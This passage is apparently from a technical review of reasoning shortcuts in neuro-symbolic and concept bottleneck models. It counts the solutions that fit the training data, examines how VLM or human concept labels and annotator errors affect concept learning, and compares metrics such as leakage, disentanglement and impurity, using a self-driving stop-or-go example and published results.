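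Afshari and colleagues then applied the discovered rule to ten other sets of boards for each kind of image. The average AUC was 0.94 for digits, 0.93 for letters, 0.88 for Japanese characters and 0.87 for clothing, matching or exceeding the scores of the best earlier methods. Some of those methods already used an equivalent rule, so the researchers credit the improvement to their image network.

A high score alone would not prove that a discovered rule is correct, because the image network trains along with each proposed rule and could learn to compensate for a faulty one, as the trained network did on CLUTRR. Afshari and colleagues avoided this problem by proving that their three rules were equivalent. Such a proof is feasible for a single Sudoku constraint but would take much more work for a full set of traffic rules.

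## Which shortcuts the labels remove and which errors they pass on

The driving example has only two concepts, so we can count exactly how many solutions fit the training data. Counting again with concept labels added shows how many shortcuts the labels remove and what remains when the labels are wrong.

### Counting the solutions

A street scene in this example contains only a pedestrian, only a red light, both, or neither. If the extractor gives the same output for all images with the same true concepts, it maps each of these four true combinations to one of the same four combinations. There are therefore 4⁴ = 256 possible maps.

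Marconato and colleagues count the maps that lead to the correct task label for every training image:

N = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

The sum runs over all maps α. Here g is a true combination of concepts, α(g) is the extractor's output, and β is the set of rules that turns concepts into a task label. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The correct map always meets the condition, so N − 1 of the maps are reasoning shortcuts.

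In the driving example, "go" follows only from "neither", so the extractor must output "neither" for those images. "Stop" follows from the other three combinations, and for each of them the extractor can output any of the three. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. When the training data include every combination, the sum reduces to a product over the task labels:

N = Π_y n_y^(n_y)

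Here n_y is the number of combinations that lead to task label y, so the driving example gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27.

Both formulas assume that the true concepts can be read from the image, which fails if a van hides the pedestrian, and that the concepts determine the task label. They also count only extractors that assign all probability to one set of concepts per image. A mixture of two solutions is also a solution, so if there are two, there are infinitely many. Such a mixture could express uncertainty between "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light", and so show which images need concept labels. However, according to *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), the vast majority of neuro-symbolic predictors treat concepts as independent, so they cannot express this uncertainty.

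### What concept labels add

A correct concept label fixes the extractor's output for one true combination. If ν_y of the combinations that lead to y have correct labels, Marconato and colleagues show that the count falls to

N = Π_y n_y^(n_y − ν_y)

The table applies this to the driving example. Its last row uses wrong labels, for which the solutions have to be counted directly.

| Concept labels, in addition to the task labels | Solutions left | Shortcuts among them |
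|---|---|---|
| none | 27 | 26 |
| correct, for pedestrian-only images | 9 | 8 |
| correct, for pedestrian-only and red-light-only images | 3 | 2 |
| correct, for all four kinds of image | 1 | 0 |
| for all four kinds, but with a red light added wherever there is a pedestrian | 1 | 1 |

Correct labels for pedestrian-only and red-light-only images leave three solutions, because they don't determine the output for images with both. Two of these solutions are shortcuts, one reporting only the pedestrian in those images and the other only the red light. Without the rule, the same labels would leave 16 maps, since the extractor could output any combination of concepts for images with both and for images with neither.

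The annotator in the last row labels every pedestrian-only image as containing both concepts. The car has to stop either way, so these labels fit the rule. The only map that satisfies all the labels and the rule is a shortcut. Concept labels therefore remove ambiguity whether or not they are right. With task labels alone, training runs from different starting points may reach different solutions, and their disagreement is a warning that some of them are wrong. Runs trained on this annotator's labels would tend to learn the same shortcut, so there would usually be no such warning.

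Labels for a single concept also help. If every image had a correct label for "pedestrian" and none for "red light", four solutions would remain. All four recognise pedestrians and detect a red light when there is no pedestrian, because nothing else could explain the stop. They differ only in whether they report a red light in images with a pedestrian. If an audit finds that an annotator is reliable on pedestrians and poor on red lights, it may be better to train on the pedestrian labels alone and use the rule to infer red lights in images without pedestrians.

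### Errors that the rule can and can't expose

An annotator's error is rule-visible if the resulting concept labels contradict the task label, and rule-invisible if they are consistent with it. The next table classifies every possible label for every kind of image.

| True concepts (task label) | Labelled "neither" | Labelled "pedestrian only" | Labelled "red light only" | Labelled "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
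| neither (go) | correct | visible | visible | visible |
| pedestrian only (stop) | visible | correct | invisible | invisible |
| red light only (stop) | visible | invisible | correct | invisible |
| both (stop) | visible | invisible | invisible | correct |

Six of the twelve possible errors are invisible, all of them in "stop" images. The same weakness in an annotator can produce both visible and invisible errors. If it labels tail lights as red traffic lights, the error is visible when the road is clear and invisible when the car has to stop for a pedestrian.

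Visible errors create a conflict in training, since no extractor can fit both the concept labels and the task label. The joint loss and abductive learning resolve the conflict in different ways, but the underlying calculation is simple if the annotator's scores are independent probabilities. A pedestrian always means "stop", so

P(pedestrian | stop) = P(pedestrian) / P(stop)

and the same holds for the red light. Consider two annotators that score the same image, which shows a pedestrian and no red light. The scores are invented for illustration.

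| | Pedestrian | Red light | P(stop) | Pedestrian, given "stop" | Red light, given "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator that misses the pedestrian | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Annotator that sees a false red light | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the label for the missed pedestrian correctly changes from absent to present. The false red light remains, and its probability rises slightly. Any false red light in a "stop" image would also remain, because dividing by P(stop) can only raise its score.

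Like abduction, a repair can pick the wrong concept. If the first annotator's two scores were swapped, the repair would replace labels that break the rule with wrong labels that satisfy it, and no later check against the rule could find the error.

An error in a concept is invisible when the concept doesn't affect the answer. If there is a pedestrian, for example, the car stops whatever the traffic light shows. Similarly, multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the other factor is. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained models on arithmetic with handwritten digits, using only the answers as labels. In 94 of 40,000 predictions, the model misread a digit but still gave the right answer, and all 94 involved multiplication by zero. When Xu changed the task so that seven behaved like zero, these errors occurred in multiplication by seven instead.

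On real driving images, the task label may do very little to correct concept errors. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* compares concept scores before and after conditioning on the task label, on a version of the driving dataset BDD-OIA with six concepts and a single stop-or-go decision. The two scores are nearly the same for most of the methods tested, because one yes-or-no answer barely constrains six concepts.

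### More rules make more errors visible

Suppose the light in the image is actually green and the second annotator also gives "green light" a score of 0.9. Adding a rule that the light can't be both red and green lowers the probability of a red light from 0.82 to 0.31 and raises that of a pedestrian to 0.97. The false red light can now be detected because it conflicts with another concept, although it still fits the task label. This only works if the annotator detects the green light. If it usually reported red and green lights together, the outcome would depend on which score was higher.

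A second task that uses the same concepts can have a similar effect. Marconato and colleagues prove that training on several tasks leaves the same number of solutions as training on one task that combines all their rules. Suppose the training data also include the correct decision for an ambulance in an emergency, which is to drive on unless there is a pedestrian. Only four of the 27 solutions predict both decisions correctly, the same four that remain when every image has a correct pedestrian label. The annotator that labels every pedestrian image with a red light still fits both rules, because neither decision depends on the light when there is a pedestrian.

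In experiments, adding a second task can greatly improve how well a model learns concepts. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a few pairs of handwritten digits. Its concept F1 score was 0 out of 100 when it learned only their sums and 37.6 when it learned only their products, but 99.8 when it learned both. Finding a second task with suitable labels is harder for street scenes than for digits.

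### Why correct labels must cover combinations

The counting formula treats each combination of concepts as a separate case, so the number of combinations that need labels grows in proportion to the total number.

Xu checked the rules of BDD-OIA and found that "road clear" is true exactly when there is no car, person, rider or other obstacle. The other 20 of its 21 concepts therefore determine "road clear", and they have 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, combinations. The 16,082 training images can cover at most about 1.5 percent of these. Many of the rest never occur on a real road and need no label, but some may just be rare, and a car may encounter them more often in another city or under a new rule.

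Lighting and weather add further cases if the extractor can treat them differently. Distinguishing day from night gives six kinds of "stop" image instead of three, and so 3⁶ = 729 solutions. Perfect labels for every daytime image would leave 27 of them, one for each way of classifying the three kinds of night image. If an annotator is unreliable at night, leaving its night labels blank avoids teaching the extractor its errors but keeps the original ambiguity for night images. The labels don't exclude any of the 27 solutions, but most are unlikely in practice because a network will carry over much of what it learned from daytime images.

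### Processing objects separately

The need to cover combinations arises because the extractor processes the whole image at once. Suppose instead that a detector cuts out each object and one classifier decides whether each cutout shows a pedestrian, a red light or neither. The classifier receives only the cutout, so it must treat a pedestrian the same way whether or not the scene also contains a red light.

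If the classifier correctly ignores all other objects, only four solutions fit the driving rule. It can identify pedestrians and red lights correctly, swap them, call both pedestrians, or call both red lights. One labelled pedestrian and one labelled red light are enough to exclude the last three, which are shortcuts. The number of labels needed then grows with the number of object types instead of the number of combinations.

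Using cutouts assumes that the detector finds every object and that each cutout contains everything the concept depends on. A cutout of a person doesn't show whether the person is on the road. Cutouts also don't help with systematic errors in the labels. If the annotator calls tail lights red traffic lights, the classifier can learn the same mistake.

Marconato and colleagues tested separate processing on the addition of two handwritten digits, using training data that included every pair of digits. Among the DeepProbLog models that fitted the data almost perfectly, 97 percent learned a shortcut without separate processing, and none did when the same network processed each digit separately.

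Separate processing did not prevent shortcuts when the training data were incomplete. Another version of the task used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd digits. A network can then read even digits as odd and still get the sums right, since a total of 12, for example, can come from either kind. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums and 0.1 on the digits.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) use a small set of labelled examples as prototypes, and the network compares new images with them. They report that this avoids shortcuts on the even-and-odd task, on a puzzle with geometric shapes and on BDD-OIA, usually without lowering task scores. The comparison spreads each label to similar images, which reduces the need for coverage in practice but would also spread the error from a wrongly labelled prototype.

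### Human labels on BDD-OIA

Even with human concept labels, DeepProbLog's concept score on BDD-OIA was only 60.5 out of 100, but the labels changed the predicted concepts in a way that fits the theory. Without concept labels, the model gave the same concept vector to all images with certain task labels. Adding concept labels made its predictions follow the true vectors much more closely, except for left turns.

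The rules can expose the mislabelled left turns, because the task label allows a turn while the concept labels rule out the conditions it requires. Training did not fix this contradiction, so an error that the rules can expose will not necessarily be corrected. Someone still has to search for contradictions or give the rules enough weight relative to the labels.

Contradictions are less common for the simpler stop decision. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* reports that the stop rule, applied to the human labels for six concepts, agrees with the dataset's stop labels in 97.1 percent of cases. In the other 2.9 percent, a concept label or the stop label is wrong, or the car had a reason to stop that the six concepts leave out. This comparison misses label errors that don't cause a disagreement, so the 97.1 percent isn't an estimate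 of the labels' accuracy.

Another result from Marconato and colleagues suggests that shortcuts are no longer the main problem once every training image has concept labels. They trained an extractor on the concept labels alone and applied the rules afterwards. Its concept score was 60.3, almost the same as with joint training, but its task score fell from 68.2 to 64.8. If the rules were resolving much of the remaining ambiguity, joint training should have improved the concepts more. Wrong labels, rare combinations and ordinary recognition mistakes probably explain most of the remaining concept errors, though the published scores don't separate these causes.

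### When the inference layer is learned

A concept bottleneck model has no fixed rules to constrain its concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of reasoning shortcuts to this case. It defines a joint reasoning shortcut as a pair of concept extractor and inference layer that achieves the maximum training likelihood without having the intended meaning.

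The intended meaning requires each learned concept to correspond to one true concept. The concepts may be in a different order and their values may be swapped, as long as the inference layer undoes these changes and always gives the right answer. A concept that means "no pedestrian" is therefore harmless if the inference layer treats it as such. This definition is more lenient than one that counts every inverted concept as a shortcut. It makes sense in their setting, where the model learns without concept labels and its concepts have no names until somebody assigns them.

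Even so, there are many more shortcuts than with fixed rules. If the inference layer can be any truth table over two concepts, 216 pairs of extractor and inference layer predict the driving labels correctly. Eight of these have the intended meaning, because the concepts can be in either order and each can be inverted or not. The other 208 are joint reasoning shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts under the fixed rule. For the task of predicting whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones.

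Full and correct concept labels prevent shortcuts in the extractor but not in the inference layer. Suppose pedestrians appear only at marked crossings in the training images, and crossings without a pedestrian are rare. The inference layer could give most of its weight to "crossing" and little to "pedestrian". The extractor would identify every concept correctly, but the car might not stop for someone who crosses the road elsewhere.

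Bortolotti and colleagues used the odd-sum task to demonstrate the problem. They trained a concept bottleneck model without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. In some runs, they also trained the inference layer directly on true concepts and their task labels. The results are F1 scores from 0 to 1.

| Concept labels | Inference layer trained on true concepts | Familiar pairs | Left-out pairs |
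|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| all | no | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| all | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

One shortcut that fits the training pairs is to replace each digit with 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtract the second number from the first. An odd digit followed by an even one gives 1, which the model learns to classify as odd. The left-out pairs give −1, a value that never occurs in training. Concept labels prevented the extractor from discarding the digits' values, but the model still failed on most left-out pairs until the inference layer had its own training.

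Even a perfect annotator would therefore not guarantee that a VLM-guided CBM learns a correct inference layer. A predictor with correct fixed rules avoids this problem.

### Testing the rules for shortcuts

Some programs can check for shortcuts before training. rsbench, the collection of tasks introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, includes a counter called countrss. With complete training data, it finds 6 solutions for a rule that three bits must all be 1, and 24 for the parity of three bits. With only one training example, the count for parity rises to 192.

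The product formula gives 65,536 solutions for the same parity task, but countrss finds fewer because it considers only solutions in which each predicted concept depends on a single true concept. On the driving rule, this restriction would leave two solutions, the correct one and the swap. Shortcut counts are therefore comparable only if they include the same kinds of map.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* tests whether any shortcut exists. The user supplies the rules and the intended meaning of each network output. A logic solver checks that the intended meanings satisfy the rules, then searches for a different set of meanings that also does. If it finds none, the rules determine the concepts. The problem is coNP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case, but the search took about half a second on the largest tasks tested.

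The researchers applied the test to eight rsbench tasks and found shortcuts in all of them. For BDD-OIA, the search reached its limit of 10,000. A repair procedure then picks a shortcut, finds an output to which it gives the wrong meaning, and fixes that output to the right meaning, repeating until no shortcut remains. BDD-OIA needed 21 fixes, one for each concept, which amounts to specifying every concept by hand. The procedure failed on SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of the same driving task. The failure may come from the implementation, because fixing all 21 outputs should leave only one solution.

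These results probably overstate the ambiguity of BDD-OIA. The researchers represented the dataset with eight hand-made examples, and adding more can only remove shortcuts. A count of zero would therefore hold for the full dataset, but a large count might fall.

The test can also miss shortcuts if it assumes that each output has a different meaning. In a task with the digits 0 to 4, it found no shortcuts under this assumption and two without it. In one of them, the network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. The training sums 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6 then become 3 + 2 and 3 + 3, which still give the correct totals. A neural network can learn this, so the count without the assumption is safer to rely on.

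The same work analyses shortcuts as symmetries, meaning relabellings that turn one solution into another. Xu shows that this analysis doesn't apply as stated to BDD-OIA and three other rsbench tasks, because it requires all outputs to share one set of values. The search for alternative solutions does not use the symmetry definition. It can show that a task needs concept labels, but not whether an annotator's labels are right, because it uses no images.

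### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a neuro-symbolic predictor on VLM concept labels in rsbench. In the benchmark's own experiments, the researchers tested CLIP as a model by training it on task labels and then extracting concepts from its internal activations. Chen and colleagues generated their images with rsbench, but their VLM supplied concepts directly to the rules rather than labeling data for another network.

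The closest evidence comes from an experiment that used correct labels for only some concepts. The rsbench researchers trained a concept bottleneck model on SDD-OIA with labels for nine important concepts on about 700 examples, and compared it with models trained on task labels alone. They then changed the rules to allow driving through red lights in an emergency.

| Model | Task F1 | Concept F1 | Task F1 after the rule change |
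|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| CBM with some concept labels | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The CBM had the best concepts and the worst task scores. The researchers attribute its low original task score to its linear inference layer, which they say was too simple for the traffic rules. So the comparison doesn't show how well a predictor with fixed rules would have done with the same concept labels.

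SDD-OIA would suit the missing experiment well. Its generator records the true concepts in every image and can vary the scenes and the rules. Researchers could train the same predictor three times, with no concept labels, with VLM labels and with true labels, then count how many errors come from the annotator and how many from shortcuts. The main drawback is that the scenes are computer-generated. The VLMs that Debole and colleagues tested labelled computer-generated objects very poorly, so an annotator's error rate might differ considerably between SDD-OIA and dashcam images.

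## Testing the trained model

Task accuracy is easiest to measure on a finished model, but it can't show whether the concepts are right, because reasoning shortcuts and learned weights can both turn wrong concepts into correct answers. Checking the concepts requires held-out images that people have labelled for each concept.

The annotator's labels are unsuitable for testing the extractor, which may have learned the annotator's errors. If both miss pedestrians at night, for example, they agree on every night scene, and each copied error raises the extractor's score. Part of the audit sample can serve as the test set if nobody used it to choose thresholds or weights.

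### Concept accuracy

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In the audit example, with 50 pedestrian scenes among 1,000, a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.80 give an F1 score of 0.53. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues use macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "present" and "absent". Here F1 for "absent" is 0.96, so the macro score is 0.75. An extractor that always answered "absent" would score 0 for "present" and 0.97 for "absent", giving a macro score of 0.49. A macro score near 0.5 can therefore come from an extractor that never detects a pedestrian.

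Unlike F1, the area under the ROC curve does not depend on the threshold that turns scores into yes or no. It is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two pedestrian scenes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three scenes without pedestrians score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the pedestrian scene scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is about 0.83.

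Ranking scenes correctly is not enough for a rule, which depends on the thresholded output. If every pedestrian scene scored 0.3 and every other scene 0.1, the ROC area would be 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the extractor would never detect a pedestrian. For a predictor with fixed rules, F1 at the threshold in use is therefore more relevant than ROC area.

### Leakage

A concept leaks if its score contains information about the task label that the true concept does not. In an example from Debole and colleagues, a model that predicts gender from photographs of celebrities stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The score may still be fairly accurate about age, so concept accuracy can miss the problem. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of concept bottleneck models by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), connects leakage to incomplete concept lists. If the task requires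 information that no concept covers, that information is either lost or hidden in the concept scores.

Debole and colleagues measure leakage by asking how well the concepts that matter least predict the task label. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the task label, weakest first. Then they train two linear classifiers on the first concept, one using its true values and the other using the model's scores, and subtract the first classifier's task F1 from the second's. They repeat this with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on up to all k. The leakage score is

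LEAK = Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / Σ_ℓ (1 − F1_true,ℓ)

where ℓ is the number of concepts used. The denominator is the total room for improvement over the true concepts. Here is an invented example with three concepts.

| Concepts used | Task F1 from true concepts | Task F1 from learned concepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| first two | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| all three | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

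The positive gaps add up to 0.35 and the room for improvement is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, so the leakage is 0.35.

The researchers checked the score on artificial data with 16 concepts, four of which determined the task label. Random concepts scored 0.02, and true concepts with added noise scored almost zero. Noisy copies of the task label scored from 0.58 to 0.96, and less noise gave a higher score. Mixing the true concepts also produced scores of about 0.6, because it spread information from the four decisive concepts over all the others.

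The leakage score has two weaknesses. Debole and colleagues point out that a model that is bad at its task will show little leakage because its concepts contain little information. The comparison also favours the learned concepts because their scores vary continuously, while the human labels are only yes or no. A score for "heavy makeup" that rises gradually with the amount of makeup may predict gender better than a yes-or-no label, and the formula would count the difference as leakage.

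### Disentanglement and impurity

Disentanglement measures whether each learned concept depends on a single true one. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, learns to predict every true concept from all the learned ones. Let R_ij be the importance of learned concept i for predicting true concept j, and P_ij the same number divided by the total importance of concept i. The score for concept i is

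D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij · log_k P_ij

and the model's score is an average that gives more weight to the more important concepts. Take a model with two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light". If all the importance of the learned "pedestrian" is for true pedestrians, its score is 1. If the split is 90 to 10 between pedestrians and red lights, the score falls to 0.53, and an even split gives 0.

Some concepts go together in reality, such as pedestrians and crossings, and a faithful extractor will reproduce that connection. Disentanglement can penalise it for doing so. The oracle impurity score allows for this by training a second random forest to predict the true concepts from the true concepts themselves, which gives a reference matrix R*. Debole and colleagues print the score as

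OIS = (2/k) · Σ_ij (R_ij − R*_ij)²

Suppose the reference gives 0.8 to the matching concept and 0.2 to the other, for both pedestrians and crossings. An extractor with the same values has an impurity of 0, although its disentanglement is only 0.28. An extractor with values of 0.6 and 0.4 would have an impurity of 0.16.

The extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights shows how the metrics differ. The table assumes that the four combinations of the two concepts are equally common.

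| Metric | Correct extractor | Swapped extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Task F1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concept F1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ROC area | 1 | 0.5 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0 |
| Disentanglement | 1 | 1 |
| Impurity | 0 | 4 |

Leakage and disentanglement don't reveal the swap, because each learned concept still depends on exactly one true concept, even though it is the wrong one. Concept accuracy and impurity do reveal it. The formula as printed gives an impurity of 4, even though Debole and colleagues describe 1 as complete misalignment. Impurity scores are therefore safer for comparing models than for judging one model on a scale from 0 to 1.

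### Five models with the same concepts

Debole and colleagues applied these metrics to five models on Shapes3D, CelebA and CUB, the same datasets they had used to compare the annotators. Three models came from published VLM-guided methods: LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. The fourth learned from LLaVA's yes-or-no answers. The fifth learned from human concept labels on CelebA and CUB, and from exact labels on Shapes3D. All five used the same expert list of concepts for each dataset. The researchers trained each model five times and chose the training settings by task F1, the only one of these measures available to a user without concept labels.

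The concept F1 and ROC figures below come from *Concepts Worth Having*, which does not include the LLaVA model. The other columns come from the journal version of the original comparison. Higher values are better except for leakage and impurity.

| Dataset and model | Task F1 | Concept F1 | ROC area | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapes3D** | | | | | | |
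| True labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| LLaVA answers | 0.54 | – | – | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| **CelebA** | | | | | | |
| Human labels | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA answers | 0.95 | – | – | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
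| LaBo | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| **CUB** | | | | | | |
| Human labels | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| LLaVA answers | 0.66 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
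| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

On Shapes3D, where the task is to detect a red pill, Label-free CBM reached a task F1 of 0.96, almost matching the model trained on true labels. Its concept F1 was 0.57, compared with about 0.46 for always answering "absent". Its concepts were also badly mixed up. For example, the score for "green object" also responded to green floors, green walls and lime objects. VLG-CBM and the LLaVA model had little leakage on this dataset but were close to useless at the task.

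On CelebA, the model with the best concepts tied for the lowest task score. VLG-CBM predicted gender with an F1 of 0.98, although its concepts were poor and its leakage was 0.92. The LLaVA model's leakage was higher, at 0.99, probably because Debole and colleagues gave LLaVA the person's gender in the prompt.

CUB is the only dataset on which a VLM-guided model did well. VLG-CBM's ROC area of 0.91 was close to the 0.97 of the model trained on human labels, and its impurity was nearly the same. However, CUB's human labels probably depend only on the species, so a model could do well just by recognising the species. Label-free CBM used the same pretrained bird network but ranked the concepts slightly worse than guessing, so VLG-CBM's result came from its labels as well as the network.

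Label-free CBM also shows why low leakage does not guarantee good concepts. Its task F1 on CUB was 0.68, one point below the human-supervised model, yet its leakage was 0.01. The true concepts already identify the species well, so the learned ones are unlikely to do better. The leakage score measures only the information that learned concepts add to the true ones, not whether they match their names.

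Models trained on human labels also leaked, with scores of 0.18, 0.41 and 0.10. On CUB, the model trained on human labels leaked the most of all five. On CelebA, "big lips" and "bald" contributed most to its leakage. All five models also predicted gender better from their full set of concept scores than a classifier could from the full set of human labels, so the scores contained information that the labels did not. Human labels greatly improve concept accuracy and disentanglement, but they don't prevent leakage.

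*Concepts Worth Having* adds a medical dataset, Derma, with about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. The concepts are seven types of lesion, and the task is to tell malignant from benign. The three VLM-guided models learned almost nothing about the lesion types. Their ROC areas were close to the chance level of 0.5 (0.57 for LaBo, 0.56 for Label-free CBM and 0.50 for VLG-CBM), against 0.91 with expert labels.

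### How much is due to the labels

Debole and colleagues attribute the poor concepts mostly to inaccurate VLM labels. The table only partly supports this, because the models also differ in other ways that could explain some of the gap. On Shapes3D and CelebA, the human-supervised model adjusted several layers of its image network during training, while Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM trained new layers on top of a frozen CLIP encoder.

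The model trained on LLaVA-Phi3's labels is a cleaner comparison because it has the same kind of network as the human-supervised model and was trained in nearly the same way. Its disentanglement was 0.20 on Shapes3D, against 0.99 for the human-supervised model, 0.39 against 0.74 on CelebA, and 0.27 against 0.75 on CUB. The main difference between the two models is the source of their labels, and its effect is large. LLaVA-Phi3 is a small, old model, so the size of the gap doesn't apply to current VLMs.

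Across all 75 trained models, the researchers found that concept accuracy correlated positively with disentanglement (0.86) and negatively with impurity (−0.76), while task F1 correlated positively with leakage (0.64, and 0.97 on CUB alone). The 75 models come from only 15 combinations of method and dataset, each trained five times with almost identical results, so the correlations rest on much less evidence than 75 independent models would provide. They are still a reason to be suspicious of using task accuracy to choose between models.

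### Two sets of concept scores

The original comparison reports different concept scores from *Concepts Worth Having*. Its 2025 preprint and journal version both list AUC(C), which they define as the area under the ROC curve. For Label-free CBM, they give 0.25 on CUB and 0.31 on Shapes3D, while *Concepts Worth Having* gives 0.45 and 0.72.

The models hardly changed, since their task F1 and disentanglement are nearly the same in both papers. The earlier numbers also make little sense as ROC areas. The LLaVA model's AUC(C) on Shapes3D is 0.17, which would mean that it ranked images in the wrong order 83 percent of the time. Reversing its scores would then produce a fairly good extractor, which is hard to believe of a model trained on nearly random labels.

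The earlier figures look more like areas under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Guessing gives an area equal to the share of positive labels, rather than the 0.5 it gives under an ROC curve. That share is 14 percent on Shapes3D, 22 percent on CelebA and 20 percent on CUB, and the worst models in the earlier table score just above these levels. Neither paper confirms this explanation, but the 2026 figures fit the definition of an ROC area and are the ones to use.

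They also make the VLM-guided models look better than the original comparison did. An area of 0.72 is well above chance, though far below the 0.99 achieved with true labels.

### Why long concept lists raise task accuracy

The published versions of these methods reach higher task scores on CUB than the table shows. They use many more concepts: 370 for Label-free CBM, 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo, compared with 112 on the expert list. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list lets more information about the class pass through the concept layer.

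This can happen even if the concepts are meaningless. Suppose an image network outputs two numbers, a and b, and a concept layer computes a + b, labeled "pedestrian", and a − b, labeled "red light". The inference layer can recover a as half the sum of the two concepts and b as half their difference, so it can do anything that a linear classifier could do with a and b directly, whatever the concepts are called.

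The same holds for longer lists. If f is the list of image features, C the matrix that computes the concepts and W the weights of the inference layer, the output is W(Cf) = (WC)f, which is also a linear classifier on f. Once there are as many independent concepts as features, W can be chosen so that WC equals any linear classifier on f. LaBo's 2,000 phrases outnumber the 768 features that Debole and colleagues list for CLIP's image encoder. Even a phrase about Grandma Moses produces a number that varies between photographs, which the classifier can use.

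Sparse weights limit the effect because each class can then use only a few concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy for what it calls the linearity problem. The remedy adds a nonlinear layer between the concepts and the classifier so that task accuracy depends on whether the concepts are relevant. The simplest precaution when comparing two models is to give both the same number of concepts. A third model with random concepts shows how much of the task score comes from the number of concepts.

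### Correcting concepts by hand

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value and recomputes the answer. Knab and colleagues describe a model that mistakes a living room for a bedroom because it gave "bed" a score of 0.8. Setting the score to 0 corrects the answer, so the fault was in the extractor. If the answer is still wrong once every concept has its true value, the fault is in the inference layer.

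With fixed rules, correcting every concept mainly tests the rules, since the answers will then be right unless the rules leave something out, such as a fallen tree. The tester learns more about the extractor by correcting one concept at a time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a road without traffic lights, and the swapped extractor reports a red light and no pedestrian. The car correctly stops. If the tester corrects only the red light, no reported concept requires stopping, so the answer changes to "go". Under correct rules, a true correction can make a right answer wrong only if another concept is also wrong. Counting how often this happens on the test set reveals errors that cancel out, as they do in many reasoning shortcuts.

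In a concept bottleneck model, changing a concept may not change the answer when it should. *Quantitative metrics in concept interpretability*, a page of documentation for a concept-learning library, gives the example of a model that decides correctly whether to cross or stop but ignores any change to the concept "ambulance". Leakage is one possible cause, since other concepts may contain the same information. However, Debole and colleagues mention settings in which leakage made models more robust to interventions, and their own experiment measures the concepts without intervening on them.

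You can also change the image instead of the concept, for example by painting over the pedestrian. The score for "pedestrian" should then fall, and the other scores should stay roughly the same. This check is particularly useful for models that use CLIP, because *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* found that CLIP wrongly predicts that concepts are present or absent in settings common to many of these models.

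### New rules and new combinations

Once people have labelled the concepts in the test images, a program can compute the correct answer under any rule that uses them. Testing a new rule therefore needs no new labels. The tester keeps the extractor, replaces the rule and compares the predictor's answers with those computed from the labelled concepts.

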